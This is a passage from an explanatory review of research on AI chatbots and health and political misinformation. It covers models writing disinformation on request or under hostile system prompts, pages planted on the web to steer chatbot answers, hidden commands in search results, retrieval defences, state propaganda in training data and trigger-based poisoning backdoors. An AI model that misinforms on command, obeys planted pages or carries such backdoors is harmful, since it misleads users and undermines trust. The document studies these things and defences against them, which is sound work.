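Reducing sycophancy can also make models less responsive to correct information. In a further comparison, half the questions were ones the model had first got wrong, and for these the added suggestion was correct. Over both halves, Opus 5 adopted 21 per cent of users' suggestions, but only 27 per cent of those from credible sources. Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent and 98 per cent respectively. System prompts that warned a model against deferring to the user lowered both rates. In open models, switching off a tiny set of weights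 that supported sycophancy also made the models less responsive to corrections from reliable sources. A lower sycophancy score can therefore mean that a model has become less likely to change its answers at all. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that sycophancy in Sonnet 5 was markedly improved over its predecessor, but this is hard to interpret without a matching figure for how often the model changes its answer when it should.

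### Requests for a falsehood the model could recognise

The clearest experiment on compliance comes from *When helpfulness backfires* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2025), which tested five models on 50 drugs that each have one brand name and one generic name. The researchers asked for a persuasive letter telling people that a drug under one name had new side effects and that they should take it under its other name. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied all 50 times, Llama3-8B 47 times and Llama3-70B 29 times. The researchers had shown earlier that all five models could match such names almost perfectly, so ignorance cannot explain the compliance.

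Telling the models that they could refuse raised the number of refusals from 0 to 32 for GPT-4 and from 0 to 31 for GPT-4o. Permission to refuse contains no medical information, so these two models must already have had the knowledge they needed. The permission made little difference to the Llama models. Chen and colleagues then combined the permission with a cue to recall how the two names relate. GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused with the right explanation 47 times out of 50, and Llama3-70B refused 46 times. Llama3-8B refused far more often than before, but mostly without giving the correct reason.

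Such cues work only if someone foresees the particular error. Chen and colleagues therefore trained two of the smaller models on 300 examples of good refusals and tested them on 100 new requests about cancer drugs. Refusals rose from 12 to 100 for GPT-4o-mini and from 30 to 99 for Llama3-8B. The training left scores on general benchmarks almost unchanged. Chen and colleagues conclude that it did not cause excessive refusal, although in their own check the retrained GPT-4o-mini carried out 15 of 20 legitimate requests and Llama3-8B only 12.

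All five models date from 2023 and 2024, and none was a reasoning model. The more recent results on false premises come from different tasks, so they cannot show whether the drug-name failure persists in newer models.

### Chatbots with instructions to misinform

An operator can request falsehoods on a larger scale, because one system prompt shapes every conversation. In *Assessing the System-Instruction Vulnerabilities of Large Language Models to Malicious Conversion*, Modi, Menz and colleagues (2025) instructed five models to answer health questions incorrectly in an authoritative, scientific tone. They asked each model ten questions, twice each. The questions, listed in the ASCO Post's *Study Finds AI Chatbots Are Vulnerable to Spreading Malicious, False Health Information*, included whether vaccines are safe and whether garlic works better than antibiotics. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama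 3.2-90B Vision and Grok Beta gave disinformation in all 20 answers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 8, for a total of 88 out of 100. Because Claude gave only 20 answers, its true rate under that instruction could be anywhere from about 19 to 64 per cent.

The false answers included scientific jargon and invented references, some attributed to real medical journals. The team also searched OpenAI's GPT Store, where customers publish their own versions of ChatGPT, for chatbots that seemed to give health disinformation. RT Magazine's *AI Chatbot Safeguards Fail to Stop Health Disinformation* reports that 97 per cent of the answers from these public chatbots were false. This rate does not apply to the store as a whole, because the team was looking for chatbots that seemed to give disinformation.

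Much of the same group returned to the subject in November 2025 with a different experiment on newer models. In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues used six public chatbots as ordinary users would, without changing the system prompts. They sent each chatbot 90 requests for disinformation on six health topics. A third of the requests were direct, and the rest disguised their purpose.

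| Chatbot (model) | Disinformation after 30 direct requests | Disinformation after 60 disguised requests |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.1) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Claude (Sonnet 4.5) | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) |
| Gemini (3.0 Pro) | 0 (0%) | 58 (97%) |
| Copilot (GPT-5) | 14 (47%) | 46 (77%) |
| Meta AI (Llama 4) | 14 (47%) | 52 (87%) |
| Grok (Grok 4) | 19 (63%) | 35 (58%) |

If the group had tested only direct requests, Gemini would have performed the same as ChatGPT and Claude. The group had also tested direct requests in 2023. ChatGPT and Gemini produced disinformation then but no longer did in the later test, while Copilot went from refusing every direct request to meeting almost half.

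Tests of persuasion show a similar division between developers. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to almost any such request. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues instructed several frontier models to argue for conspiracy theories and allowed them to lie. GPT-5.2 refused almost entirely, but others complied. Adding an instruction to use only accurate information made the arguments much less persuasive to readers. This instruction helps an honest operator whose chatbot behaves in unintended ways, but a hostile operator would leave it out.

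The most direct evidence on how newer models respond to hostile system prompts comes from developers, and it is mixed. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows system prompts that ask for claims it can recognise as false, when it rates those claims as low in harm. In June, Anthropic had also noted a minor regression in Sonnet 5's resistance to harmful system prompts. Neither finding means that these models would tell users that garlic replaces antibiotics, since that claim is plainly harmful. Modi and colleagues' 2025 experiment covers only older models, as does part of the newest literature. *Evaluating DeepSeek in Real-World Clinical Scenarios on Performance and Safeguards*, published in November 2026, reports that DeepSeek-V3 and R1 produced nearly all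 the medical disinformation that researchers requested, but both models were almost two years old by then.

### What such experiments can establish

One successful attempt is enough to show that a model can fail. Changing a single condition can also show what causes the failure. For example, GPT-4o refused 31 of the 50 letter requests it had previously fulfilled when it was told it could refuse. It is harder to show that a model reliably resists. A model that fails on none of 90 requests could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent on similar requests, and an attacker can try wordings and topics that the researchers did not.

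These percentages don't measure how often users receive false answers. The researchers chose the claims, and Modi and colleagues (2025) instructed all their chatbots to misinform, which presumably few operators do. Estimating a rate of harm from the 88 per cent figure would require knowing how many such chatbots exist and how many people consult them. In *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information*, Menczer (2026) argues that nobody outside the companies can currently find this out, because no record of a harmful answer exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting one.

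### Whether a liar needs a chatbot

A fair objection to tests in which a user requests a false article is that the user already knows it is false and, if determined, could write it without a model. People spread falsehoods about vaccines long before language models existed.

The usual reply is that models make misinformation cheap to produce. Wei and colleagues describe how models can translate a falsehood and adapt it to local conditions, tailor it to a reader's ideology or emotional state, and simulate commenters to make it look popular. Menczer describes the cost of personalised health misinformation as negligible. Ashley Hopkins, senior author of Modi and colleagues' 2025 study, told Reuters that malicious actors will inevitably try to exploit a technology open to misuse (*It's too easy to make AI chatbots lie about health information*, Cyprus Mail, 2025). These are good reasons to expect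 more false text but weaker reasons to expect more false belief, since cheap text is of little help to a campaign that already has plenty of text and lacks readers.

The objection is weaker against a chatbot with a hostile system prompt. Someone who writes a false pamphlet cannot answer each worried parent's follow-up questions, but the chatbot can, in thousands of conversations at once, and it looks like any other assistant to the parent. The objection also doesn't apply when nobody is lying. Chen and colleagues point out that a patient who doesn't know that two names refer to the same painkiller may ask in good faith why one is safer and receive a persuasive answer.

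## Experiments with false pages planted on the web

Someone who controls neither the user's question nor the chatbot's instructions can still publish a false web page for the chatbot to find. Researchers and journalists have tried this on the open web and in simulated searches. Their success rates range from zero to more than three-quarters, partly because some counted any answer that included the false content and others counted only answers that endorsed it.

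### One question from search to answer

Guerra and colleagues made up the claim that many of the small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are red, a claim that a visitor might ask a chatbot about. They published a page in which a fictitious Professor Benji Nato explains that red shows up best in humid haze.

Users normally can't see the search that ChatGPT runs before it answers. Guerra and colleagues could observe it because the ChatGPT website left a log in the user's browser. ChatGPT sent several batches of queries, drew on a small part of what came back and cited even less. Their analysis of one set of difficult research questions covered 229 pages that ChatGPT cited and 9,358 that it retrieved but did not cite.

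A chatbot removes the warning signs that a reader could see on an ordinary results page. When it selects which pages to read, the reader can no longer see that the other results about the airshow never mention red paint. When it writes the answer, the reader also loses sight of the unfamiliar publisher and the look of the page, and is left with a link at most. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) found that AI search engines return a more diverse set of domains than traditional ones, but that users receive a summary with only a few references. The extra diversity is therefore of little use to them.

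### Fifty-six invented topics

The red aircraft were one of 56 data voids that Guerra and colleagues built for a study published in October 2026. Two of the researchers drafted 90 false claims about business, health, law, politics and technology, and the others removed any that could do harm or already had material online. ChatGPT then wrote one page of 700 to 1,000 words for each remaining claim, in the style of a professional publication. The pages contained invented figures and names, such as Professor Nato, so that the team could recognise its own material in an answer.

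The team put 20 pages on an established site more than six years old (high visibility), 21 on new sites that it reported to Google (medium), and 15 on new sites that it left search engines to discover (low). After 25 days it asked ChatGPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash and Perplexity's Sonar Pro about every topic in a neutral, an excited and a sceptical tone, which produced 504 responses.

Planted content appeared in 156 cases, or 31 per cent. The chatbot cited the page in 144 of these, used its content without a link in 5, and only listed the link in 7. No low-visibility pages appeared, and excluding them raises the rate to 42.3 per cent.

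"Success" here means that the response included the planted content or its link, even if it quoted the page to cast doubt on it. No human readers took part, so the 31 per cent figure does not measure whether people believed the content. The questions contained the planted terms or claims because the team assumed that someone had already told the user about them. The test therefore excluded more general questions, such as a parent asking which supplements are safe for children without naming one.

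The kind of topic made a large difference:

| Kind of topic | Example | Responses with planted content | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detail attached to recent news | Red aircraft at the Singapore Airshow | 44 of 90 (49%) | 3.57 |
| Newly coined term | "Algorithmic sanctuary zones" | 33 of 99 (33%) | 1.19 |
| Outdated term with a new meaning | "Heart balm actions", once lawsuits over emotional harm, as claims for pregnant women | 31 of 108 (29%) | 1.10 |
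| Known idea under an unfamiliar name | "Dual proof login" for two-factor authentication | 29 of 108 (27%) | 0.74 |
| Conspiracy theory | Governments using 5G towers to push people into rural areas | 19 of 99 (19%) | 0.29 |

The odds of an event are its chance of happening divided by its chance of not happening, so a page with a 20 per cent chance of appearing has odds of 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. An odds ratio is the number by which a condition multiplies those odds. If a page on an average topic had a 20 per cent chance of appearing, a page on breaking news with the same site, chatbot and wording would have odds of 0.25 × 3.57 = 0.89, or a chance of about 47 per cent. A page on a conspiracy theory would have a chance of about 7 per cent. Each ratio compares one kind of topic with the average of all five, and only breaking news and conspiracy theories differed reliably from that average.

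Guerra and colleagues suggest that false claims about breaking news benefit from search engines' preference for recent pages and from being attached to a real event, while a loaded question may trigger a chatbot's safeguards. They did not test either explanation. Results also varied widely by topic. A claim that green jackets at a summit in New Delhi were coordinated political branding appeared in all nine responses, and the 5G claim appeared in none.

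Visibility had the strongest effect, with odds ratios of 17.5 for high, 3.43 for medium and 0.02 for low. The 17.5 is so high partly because it compares the established site with an average that includes the low-visibility sites, where nothing succeeded. The odds of success on the established site were about 5 times those on the medium-visibility sites, and the raw success rates were 56 and 29 per cent. All the high-visibility pages were on one domain, so the result may partly reflect something peculiar to that site. The success rate for low-visibility pages may not stay at zero, since search engines could find them after the 25 days.

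### What the user can change

The choice of chatbot made little difference on average. Planted content appeared in 33 per cent of Gemini's responses and 30 per cent of those from each of the other two. But Gemini and ChatGPT differed sharply by type of site. For pages on the established site, the rate was 78 per cent for Gemini and 38 per cent for ChatGPT, while for pages on the medium-visibility sites it was 14 per cent for Gemini and 43 per cent for ChatGPT. This may be because Gemini searched through Google, which indexed the established site automatically. A user can't use this difference to choose a chatbot without knowing where the false page is.

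Wording questions sceptically did little to keep planted content out of the responses. The content appeared in 28 per cent of responses to sceptical questions, 31 per cent of responses to neutral ones and 34 per cent of responses to excited ones, and these differences could be due to chance. When questions repeated more of the planted page's vocabulary, the rate rose from 31 to 39 per cent, so a manipulator may gain by teaching people which terms to search for.

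Scepticism in the question helped more with warnings. Of the 149 responses that cited or used a planted page, only 40 (26.8 per cent) contained any hedge or caution about it. The share was 41 per cent for sceptical questions and 16 per cent for neutral ones. Planted content appeared without a warning in 15 per cent of all responses to sceptical questions and 25 per cent of all responses to neutral ones. The success rate alone does not show this useful reduction. But even when the question was sceptical, Gemini gave a warning in only 5 of the 17 responses that cited or used the page.

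### Optimising pages for AI answers

Website owners have long adjusted their pages to rank higher in search results. The equivalent for chatbots is generative engine optimisation, which means writing or arranging a page so that AI answers include it. Guerra and colleagues cite earlier work in which adding citations to a page ranked fifth raised its presence in AI answers by up to 115 per cent.

Before building their own pages, the researchers examined which features ChatGPT seemed to favour. Pages that looked like evidence, with figures, technical terms and references, were more likely to appear in its searches and to be cited. Fluently written pages were less likely to appear or be cited. These are correlations across existing pages, so they don't establish that adding a statistic to a page causes ChatGPT to cite it.

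The planted pages tested this more directly. Forty-six had five of the favoured features and ten had none, with no detectable difference in how often the two groups succeeded. The data rule out a doubling of the odds of success, but not a smaller effect. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier work, because optimisation should matter most when several pages compete to answer the same question, and a planted page in a data void has almost no competition.

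A cruder method is for companies to publish an article that ranks their own product first. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that such an article, even on the company's own website, was enough to get the claim into AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of Google's results. Lily Ray, a search optimisation specialist who called the tactic "remarkably simple", told the BBC journalist Thomas Germain how widespread it was, and he decided to try it.

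### A hot-dog contest and an invented disease

In February 2026 Germain published an article on his personal website ranking technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs. He put himself first, claiming to have eaten 7.5 hot dogs at a South Dakota championship that does not exist. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he recalls that Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours. According to Gizmodo's *You Can ‘Hack’ ChatGPT to Become the World’s Best Anything*, the Gemini app and AI Overviews copied the text almost word for word.

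Anthropic's Claude did not repeat the false claim. Futurism reported that Claude wasn't fooled, while Gizmodo acknowledged that it may just have been slower to pick up the page. A single test can't distinguish a chatbot that never retrieves a false page from one that retrieves and rejects it, because both give the same answer.

When Gizmodo asked again later, Google's overview stated that no prominent technology journalists were known for competitive hot-dog eating. ChatGPT, after some prompting, traced the story to a single misleading or humorous source. By then, news reports about the hoax had filled the void in search results, and the companies may also have corrected this one case. But the weakness remained when the Scientific American journalist who interviewed Germain searched for another of his inventions, the best traffic officers at hula-hooping, and Google's overview described two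 of them as real.

Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider tried and failed to take the title by writing an article about a later contest. Germain thinks his claim had the advantage because a BBC article and several blog posts had repeated it, even though the BBC article called it false. If he is right, debunking a false claim can strengthen its position in search while also giving the chatbot the information to correct it.

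An earlier hoax, from early 2024, went further. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition in which too much blue light supposedly causes sore eyes and pinkish eyelids. They posted two blog entries and two preprints (research papers not yet checked by reviewers), according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, which draws on an April 2026 *Nature* report. The lead author's name translates as "lying loser". The papers thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise, and at least one stated that it was made up.

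By April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot was calling bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition". Gemini attributed it to blue light, and ChatGPT advised users on whether their symptoms fitted. Some of these answers were to questions that described symptoms without naming the disease. That makes the case more worrying than Guerra and colleagues' experiment, in which every question contained a planted term or claim. But Osmanovic Thunström explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that ChatGPT and similar systems reached bixonimania only after suggesting and ruling out allergies, conjunctivitis and other real conditions.

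She had targeted training data rather than retrieval. Her account doesn't separate the two, but the first answers came quickly, which suggests that live web search played a part.

Legal Insurrection's *Bixonimania* (2026) reports that three researchers at an Indian medical institute then cited the preprints as genuine in *Cureus*, a peer-reviewed journal, and that their paper was retracted after the hoax came to light. Osmanovic Thunström believes the citation made chatbots treat the condition as more credible, since a peer-reviewed paper now mentioned it by name. She also suspects that academics increasingly rely on AI without reading their sources. That would explain why the researchers cited a paper with such a lead author, but it doesn't establish that a chatbot supplied the reference.

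### When reliable pages compete

All these tests used subjects on which almost nothing else had been written. Guerra and colleagues could not say how planted pages fare on well-covered subjects. That question is also at issue in the dispute over whether Russian propaganda reaches chatbots by design or through data voids. Simulated searches give some idea of the answer, because the researchers control every result.

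For *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) built four imaginary worlds containing 15,476 articles in total, so that models could not answer from memory. For each of 587 questions, they put one false article at the top of the first search's results. Other articles still contained the true answer, and the models could search as often as they liked. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1 to 18.2 per cent, and that of o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model, fell from 48.4 to 16.7 per cent. GPT-5 averaged 6.6 searches and page reads per question, only slightly more than the 6.5 before, and the models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool got 93 per cent right with the false article present and 98 per cent without it.

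This suggests that a false page can mislead a model even without a data void, since one plausible page can outweigh several true ones. However, the models are now old and were not instructed to check their sources. Because the world was imaginary, they also lacked the background knowledge that would help a model reject a false claim about, say, vaccines.

Shah and Ozgur suspect that models put too much trust in whatever comes first, but they did not test this by moving the false article lower. In *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*, Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) varied the position of planted pages in the results given to Gemini 3 Flash, and found no significant effect when three planted pages were present. The number of different sources mattered much more. The model endorsed a false claim in 39 per cent of cases when one page supported it, 55 per cent when two apparently independent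 pages did, and 77 per cent when three did. Repeating a single source had almost no effect.

In their main experiment, Chen, Ren and colleagues counted a manipulation as successful only if the model recommended the manipulator's product or service, a stricter standard than Guerra and colleagues used. They took real Google results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology and replaced up to three of the ten results with planted ones. The average success rate across six kinds of manipulation and 13 models was 13.4 per cent. The rate was zero for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.8 per cent for GPT-5.4-mini and 31.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash.

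The choice of model mattered a great deal here, whereas Guerra and colleagues found no large average effect. This is probably partly because the studies define success differently: a chatbot that cites a page and warns against it counts as a success for the manipulator in one study and a failure in the other. Guerra and colleagues also did not test any Claude models. A failed attack can still have some influence. When the planted pages cited one another in a chain, 15 per cent of the answers that stopped short of a recommendation still moved noticeably towards the false claim.

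Hidden commands to the model succeeded in only 0.3 per cent of cases. On Gemini 3 Flash, hidden false facts succeeded in 18.2 per cent of cases and hidden commands in 2.3 per cent. Developers have evidently made more progress in stopping models from obeying web pages than in stopping them from accepting false claims.

### Defences at the retrieval step

A search system can rate its sources before the model reads them. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a simple method that multiplies each document's relevance score by a reliability score for its type of source. In a collection of 120 health documents, the system retrieved less planted content with this method, and its precision improved.

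Credibility ratings are harder to use on the open web, because a person or model must first rate the sites that have no rating. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) gives examples of Llama 3.3 attempting this. The model gave migrationcenter.co.uk a medium rating because the name suggested immigration services, but the rating service Media Bias/Fact Check rates its credibility as low. The model correctly gave another site a low rating, but only because it had little information about the site, and the same rule would give every honest new site a low rating too. A rating based on a site's age would have favoured the six-year-old domain where Guerra and colleagues had their best results.

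Rating the content itself avoids this problem. In *Beyond Belief* (2026), three older models scored genuine information between 2.1 and 2.4 points above misinformation on a seven-point credibility scale. But the misinformation included claims that fact-checkers had already examined, and a model has no fact-check to draw on for a claim in a data void.

Search companies can also demote or block whole sites. Google's spam policy now covers attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results. SEO Sherpa's *Google Just Closed the AI Search Loophole* dates the change to 15 May 2026 and lists demotion and complete removal as penalties. The policy is not evidence of how many planted pages Google catches. Blocking a shared host would also block legitimate pages. Guerra and colleagues, for example, put their medium-visibility pages on GitHub Pages, a free service that hosts many legitimate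 projects.

A strict rule requiring a second source would have excluded all 56 of Guerra and colleagues' claims, because each had only one page behind it. It would also have excluded any true story that only one outlet had reported, which is common in the first hours of breaking news. A manipulator can respond by publishing more pages, and the rise from 39 to 77 per cent in the simulated search shows how well that can work. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that research a question over many searches, calls this the "corroboration trap" and cites a test of ten such systems in which they became worse at recognising suspicious evidence when several planted pages agreed. The sources need to be independent, and the number of pages is a poor guide to that. Chen, Ren and colleagues recommend tracing where each claim originated and checking whether the sources are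 really separate, but they did not test a system that does so.

Even a perfect filter for false pages would miss true pages that lead a model to a wrong answer. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) planted pages that were entirely true but answered a slightly different question from the user's. Accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by as much as 17.3.

Warning models in the prompt helps somewhat. When Chen, Ren and colleagues prompted models to scrutinise sources, cross-check claims and look out for injected commands, the attacks' success rate fell from 31.4 to 24.6 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1 to 12.9 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 17.4 to 6.1 for MiniMax-M2.7. Having a model review its own answer is less promising. On a credibility scale from 0 to 1, models gave their own successfully manipulated answers an average of 0.61, while a separate model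 that didn't know about the attack gave them 0.30.

Greater suspicion can also lead a model to reject legitimate products. The same team measured this by asking about add-ons for OpenClaw, a real AI assistant. When the search results included planted pages, GPT-5.4-mini recommended a fabricated add-on in all ten cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Without planted pages, Claude rejected OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight cases out of ten, while GPT-5.4-mini gave a sound answer every time.

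The remaining option is to let the claim through and warn the reader that little supports it. Google tried something similar in search, with a banner that appeared when results were of low quality. *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search* (2025) found the banner on only 0.02 per cent of the queries in its sample, and it appeared inconsistently over short periods. By the researchers' definitions, there were up to 50 times as many data voids as results pages with a banner. They have not seen the banner since August 2024, possibly because Google had improved its results so much that it was no longer needed. Guerra and colleagues want chatbots to flag thinly supported claims without dismissing niche or minority views, but they concede that telling the two apart may need human judgement.

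## Studies of propaganda and falsehood in training data

A search engine can drop a false page once someone reports it, but text that a model has trained on is harder to remove because it survives only as small changes spread across the model's weights. *State media control influences large language models*, by Waight, Yang and colleagues (*Nature*, May 2026), is the fullest attempt to trace propaganda into those weights. Its six studies range from the contents of training sets to the answers of commercial chatbots. Waight and colleagues acknowledge that each result has other, possibly harmless, explanations, and they base their argument on how the six results fit together.

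### From Chinese newspapers to chatbot answers

The first study looked for Chinese state propaganda in an open training set. The team had 530,694 newspaper articles that followed scripts from China's central government, and 198,872 more from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They searched for long runs of words from these articles in the Chinese part of CulturaX, a training set drawn from Common Crawl, the public web archive that many developers use. About 3.1 million documents matched, which is 1.64 per cent of the Chinese documents and 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Documents that mentioned football or the weather matched at about the average rate, while the rate for those that mentioned political leaders or institutions ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news site,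 so most of the state's wording reached the training set through other sites.

This was a direct count, but developers of commercial models rarely publish their training data, so the second study tested the models themselves for traces of the same text. The team gave each model the first ten words of 20-word phrases distinctive of state media. The models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, at least as high a rate as for phrases typical of the Chinese web. A model that can complete a phrase was very probably trained on it, but this doesn't show whether the phrase affects the model's opinions.

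Only the third study tested that effect directly. The researchers further trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open model from Meta that had been trained on relatively little Chinese text. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on other state-controlled news from the same dates and on the same topics, and a third on a random sample of the Chinese web. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the first copy gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's in nearly 80 per cent of comparisons. All three kinds of text made answers more favourable, so part of the effect comes from training on more Chinese of any kind, but the scripted articles had the strongest effect. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles described China as a democratic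 country.

This link is causal, at least for that model. It is less clear how far this applies to commercial models, whose training data has such articles scattered through far more text. Training on thousands of these articles at the end may have an unusually strong effect on a model with little ability in Chinese.

In the fourth study, the team put the same questions to commercial models in Chinese and in English, on the theory that a model draws most on training text in the language of the question. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which. For questions about China, they judged the answer to the Chinese version more favourable to the government 75.3 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for other questions. With a language model as the judge, the rate for questions about China ranged from 68.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet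 to 88.2 per cent for Claude Opus. The fifth study found the same pattern with questions that real users had asked, including 822 from logs of ChatGPT conversations.

These comparisons show that the language of a question changes the answer, but not that state media is the reason, because people who write in Chinese may simply think better of China. Patriotism alone would not explain why several of the models also answered more favorably in Chinese about Russia and North Korea, but not about Britain or the United States. State media would explain this pattern, but so would a more general difference in opinion between people who write in Chinese and those who write in English.

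The sixth study extended the comparison to 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. The less press freedom a country had, the more favourable the models were to its government in the local language than in English. China was not among the 37, so this was a fresh test of the theory. The result held when Chinese or Spanish replaced English as the comparison language. It is still a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, including how much people there write online.

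The commercial models in these studies are now old, but Waight and colleagues have since rerun the main audits on current models for a companion website. Across 38 countries, less press freedom went with more favourable answers in the local language (a correlation of −0.89, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship). Every current model they tested was still more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed far more of the state-media phrases, but they completed more phrases from the general web too, so the increase partly reflects better memory for text of every kind. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, was the most favourable to China in both languages. Training data may not fully explain this, since Chinese developers also work under their government's rules.

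All six studies concern favourable answers or the text behind them, and a favourable answer can be true. Waight and colleagues also consider the influence to date indirect and unintentional, because the Chinese state wrote this material for newspaper readers and app users. They worry that governments now have a reason to write for models.

### Which news outlets remain in the archives

The supply of training text is changing in a way that may help such governments. Li, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, extracted 118 million state-media articles from a widely used pair of training sets. They define state media broadly enough to include independent public broadcasters such as the BBC. In the English data, the share of state-media pages that came from government-controlled outlets rose from 39 per cent in 2013 to 93 per cent in 2025. (They applied 2025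 ratings of each outlet to every year. With 2022 ratings, the rise is from 33 to 82 per cent.)

The 93 per cent mostly reflects a decline in independent state media. Over the same period, state media of all kinds fell from 0.36 to 0.19 per cent of English pages. Controlled outlets rose only slightly, from about 0.14 to 0.18 per cent, while independent outlets fell from about 0.22 to 0.01 per cent. Li and colleagues attribute the steep fall since 2024 to publishers telling web crawlers to stay away, often to keep AI companies from using their work without paying. Controlled outlets seldom do this, since their purpose is to be read.

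In some smaller languages, much of the training data comes from state media. State media supplies 17.8 per cent of Uyghur pages, and a little over half of those, or roughly one Uyghur page in ten, come from government-controlled outlets. For Belarusian the figure is about one in twenty. A high share of state media isn't a problem in itself. In Nynorsk, one of the two written forms of Norwegian, it supplies 7.7 per cent of pages, all from independent broadcasters. But a high share does mean that a single government can affect a large part of a model's training data in that language, which is when Waight and colleagues expect influence to be strongest.

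Li and colleagues put the share of state media in Chinese-language training data at only 0.2 per cent, whereas Waight and colleagues matched 1.64 per cent to a much narrower set of articles. The two studies used different training sets and different methods. Li and colleagues counted pages on the outlets' own websites, while Waight and colleagues also caught the same wording wherever else it appeared. Counting by website can evidently miss most of the propaganda in a training set.

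### The Pravda network in Common Crawl

The Pravda network of automated pro-Kremlin sites looks like a deliberate attempt to influence language models through their training data, which Chinese newspapers may have done by accident. DFRLab, the Atlantic Council's digital forensics lab, believes this is the network's purpose but gives only circumstantial evidence. The sites use AI tools to publish in enormous volume, and they offer crawlers a full directory of their pages. The volume is stronger evidence, because any site that wants visitors from search engines may publish a directory.

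Common Crawl held 37 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. It adds roughly two billion pages in a typical monthly release, so even if all 40,000 had arrived in one month, they would have made up 0.002 per cent of that release. DFRLab calls the number paltry by comparison, yet predicts that it will "almost certainly" skew future models' output on matters of interest to Russian foreign policy. DFRLab's data cannot support that degree of confidence, because the training data of the model it tested, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, ends in December 2023, and most Pravda articles are newer.

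DFRLab could test older propaganda, with mixed results. It gave the model the opening of a January 2023 article in which the Russian state broadcaster RT advanced a well-known falsehood about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model continued the article almost word for word, probably in part because Common Crawl had archived it at least 17 times during 2023. The archive also held nearly 10,000 pages from Reliable Russian News, a site run by the Russian operation Doppelgänger, but DFRLab could not get the model to reproduce any of them. For many sites in Glassbridge, a network run by Chinese public relations firms, the archive had captured only empty shells of the pages that DFRLab checked, because of the way the pages were built.

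DFRLab rightly concludes that a page in Common Crawl is not necessarily in a model's training data, since Meta filters what it collects. But the test detects only memorised text, and a model can train on a page without being able to reproduce it. The RT result, by contrast, could overstate the risk to users, because DFRLab prompted the base model, before any post-training, with the article's own first sentence. A chatbot built on that model might still identify the story as false when asked about it.

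### What 250 documents did

To support its warning, DFRLab cites October 2025 research as showing that 250 malicious documents can "compromise the answers" of very large models. The paper it cites, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025), showed something much narrower.

Researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Models whose training data included 250 poisoned documents produced gibberish whenever a prompt contained a particular trigger phrase, and normal text otherwise. A hundred poisoned documents were not enough, but 250 were enough at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the poisoned text made up 0.00016 per cent of the total. Earlier researchers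 had assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models impractical to attack.

Souly and colleagues also trained a model to switch from English to German after a trigger. Another trigger, which they introduced when fine-tuning finished chat models, made the models comply with harmful requests they would otherwise refuse. Every fault depended on a trigger, and none involved a false claim about the world. Ordinary users would not type the trigger phrase, so a chatbot that breaks down after it would be of little use to a propagandist.

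The number may also not carry over to false claims. A made-up trigger phrase appears nowhere else in the training data, so no other text counteracts what the model learns about it, whereas the training data contains plenty of other text about vaccines that could counteract a lie about them. A lie in a data void, where little else has been written on the topic, might need few documents, but Souly and colleagues did not test that.

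DFRLab states that the only fix for a poisoned model is to retrain it from scratch. Souly and colleagues found that more training on clean text gradually weakened the language-switching fault. They did not test whether any fault planted in pre-training would survive realistic post-training.

### Planting a false claim

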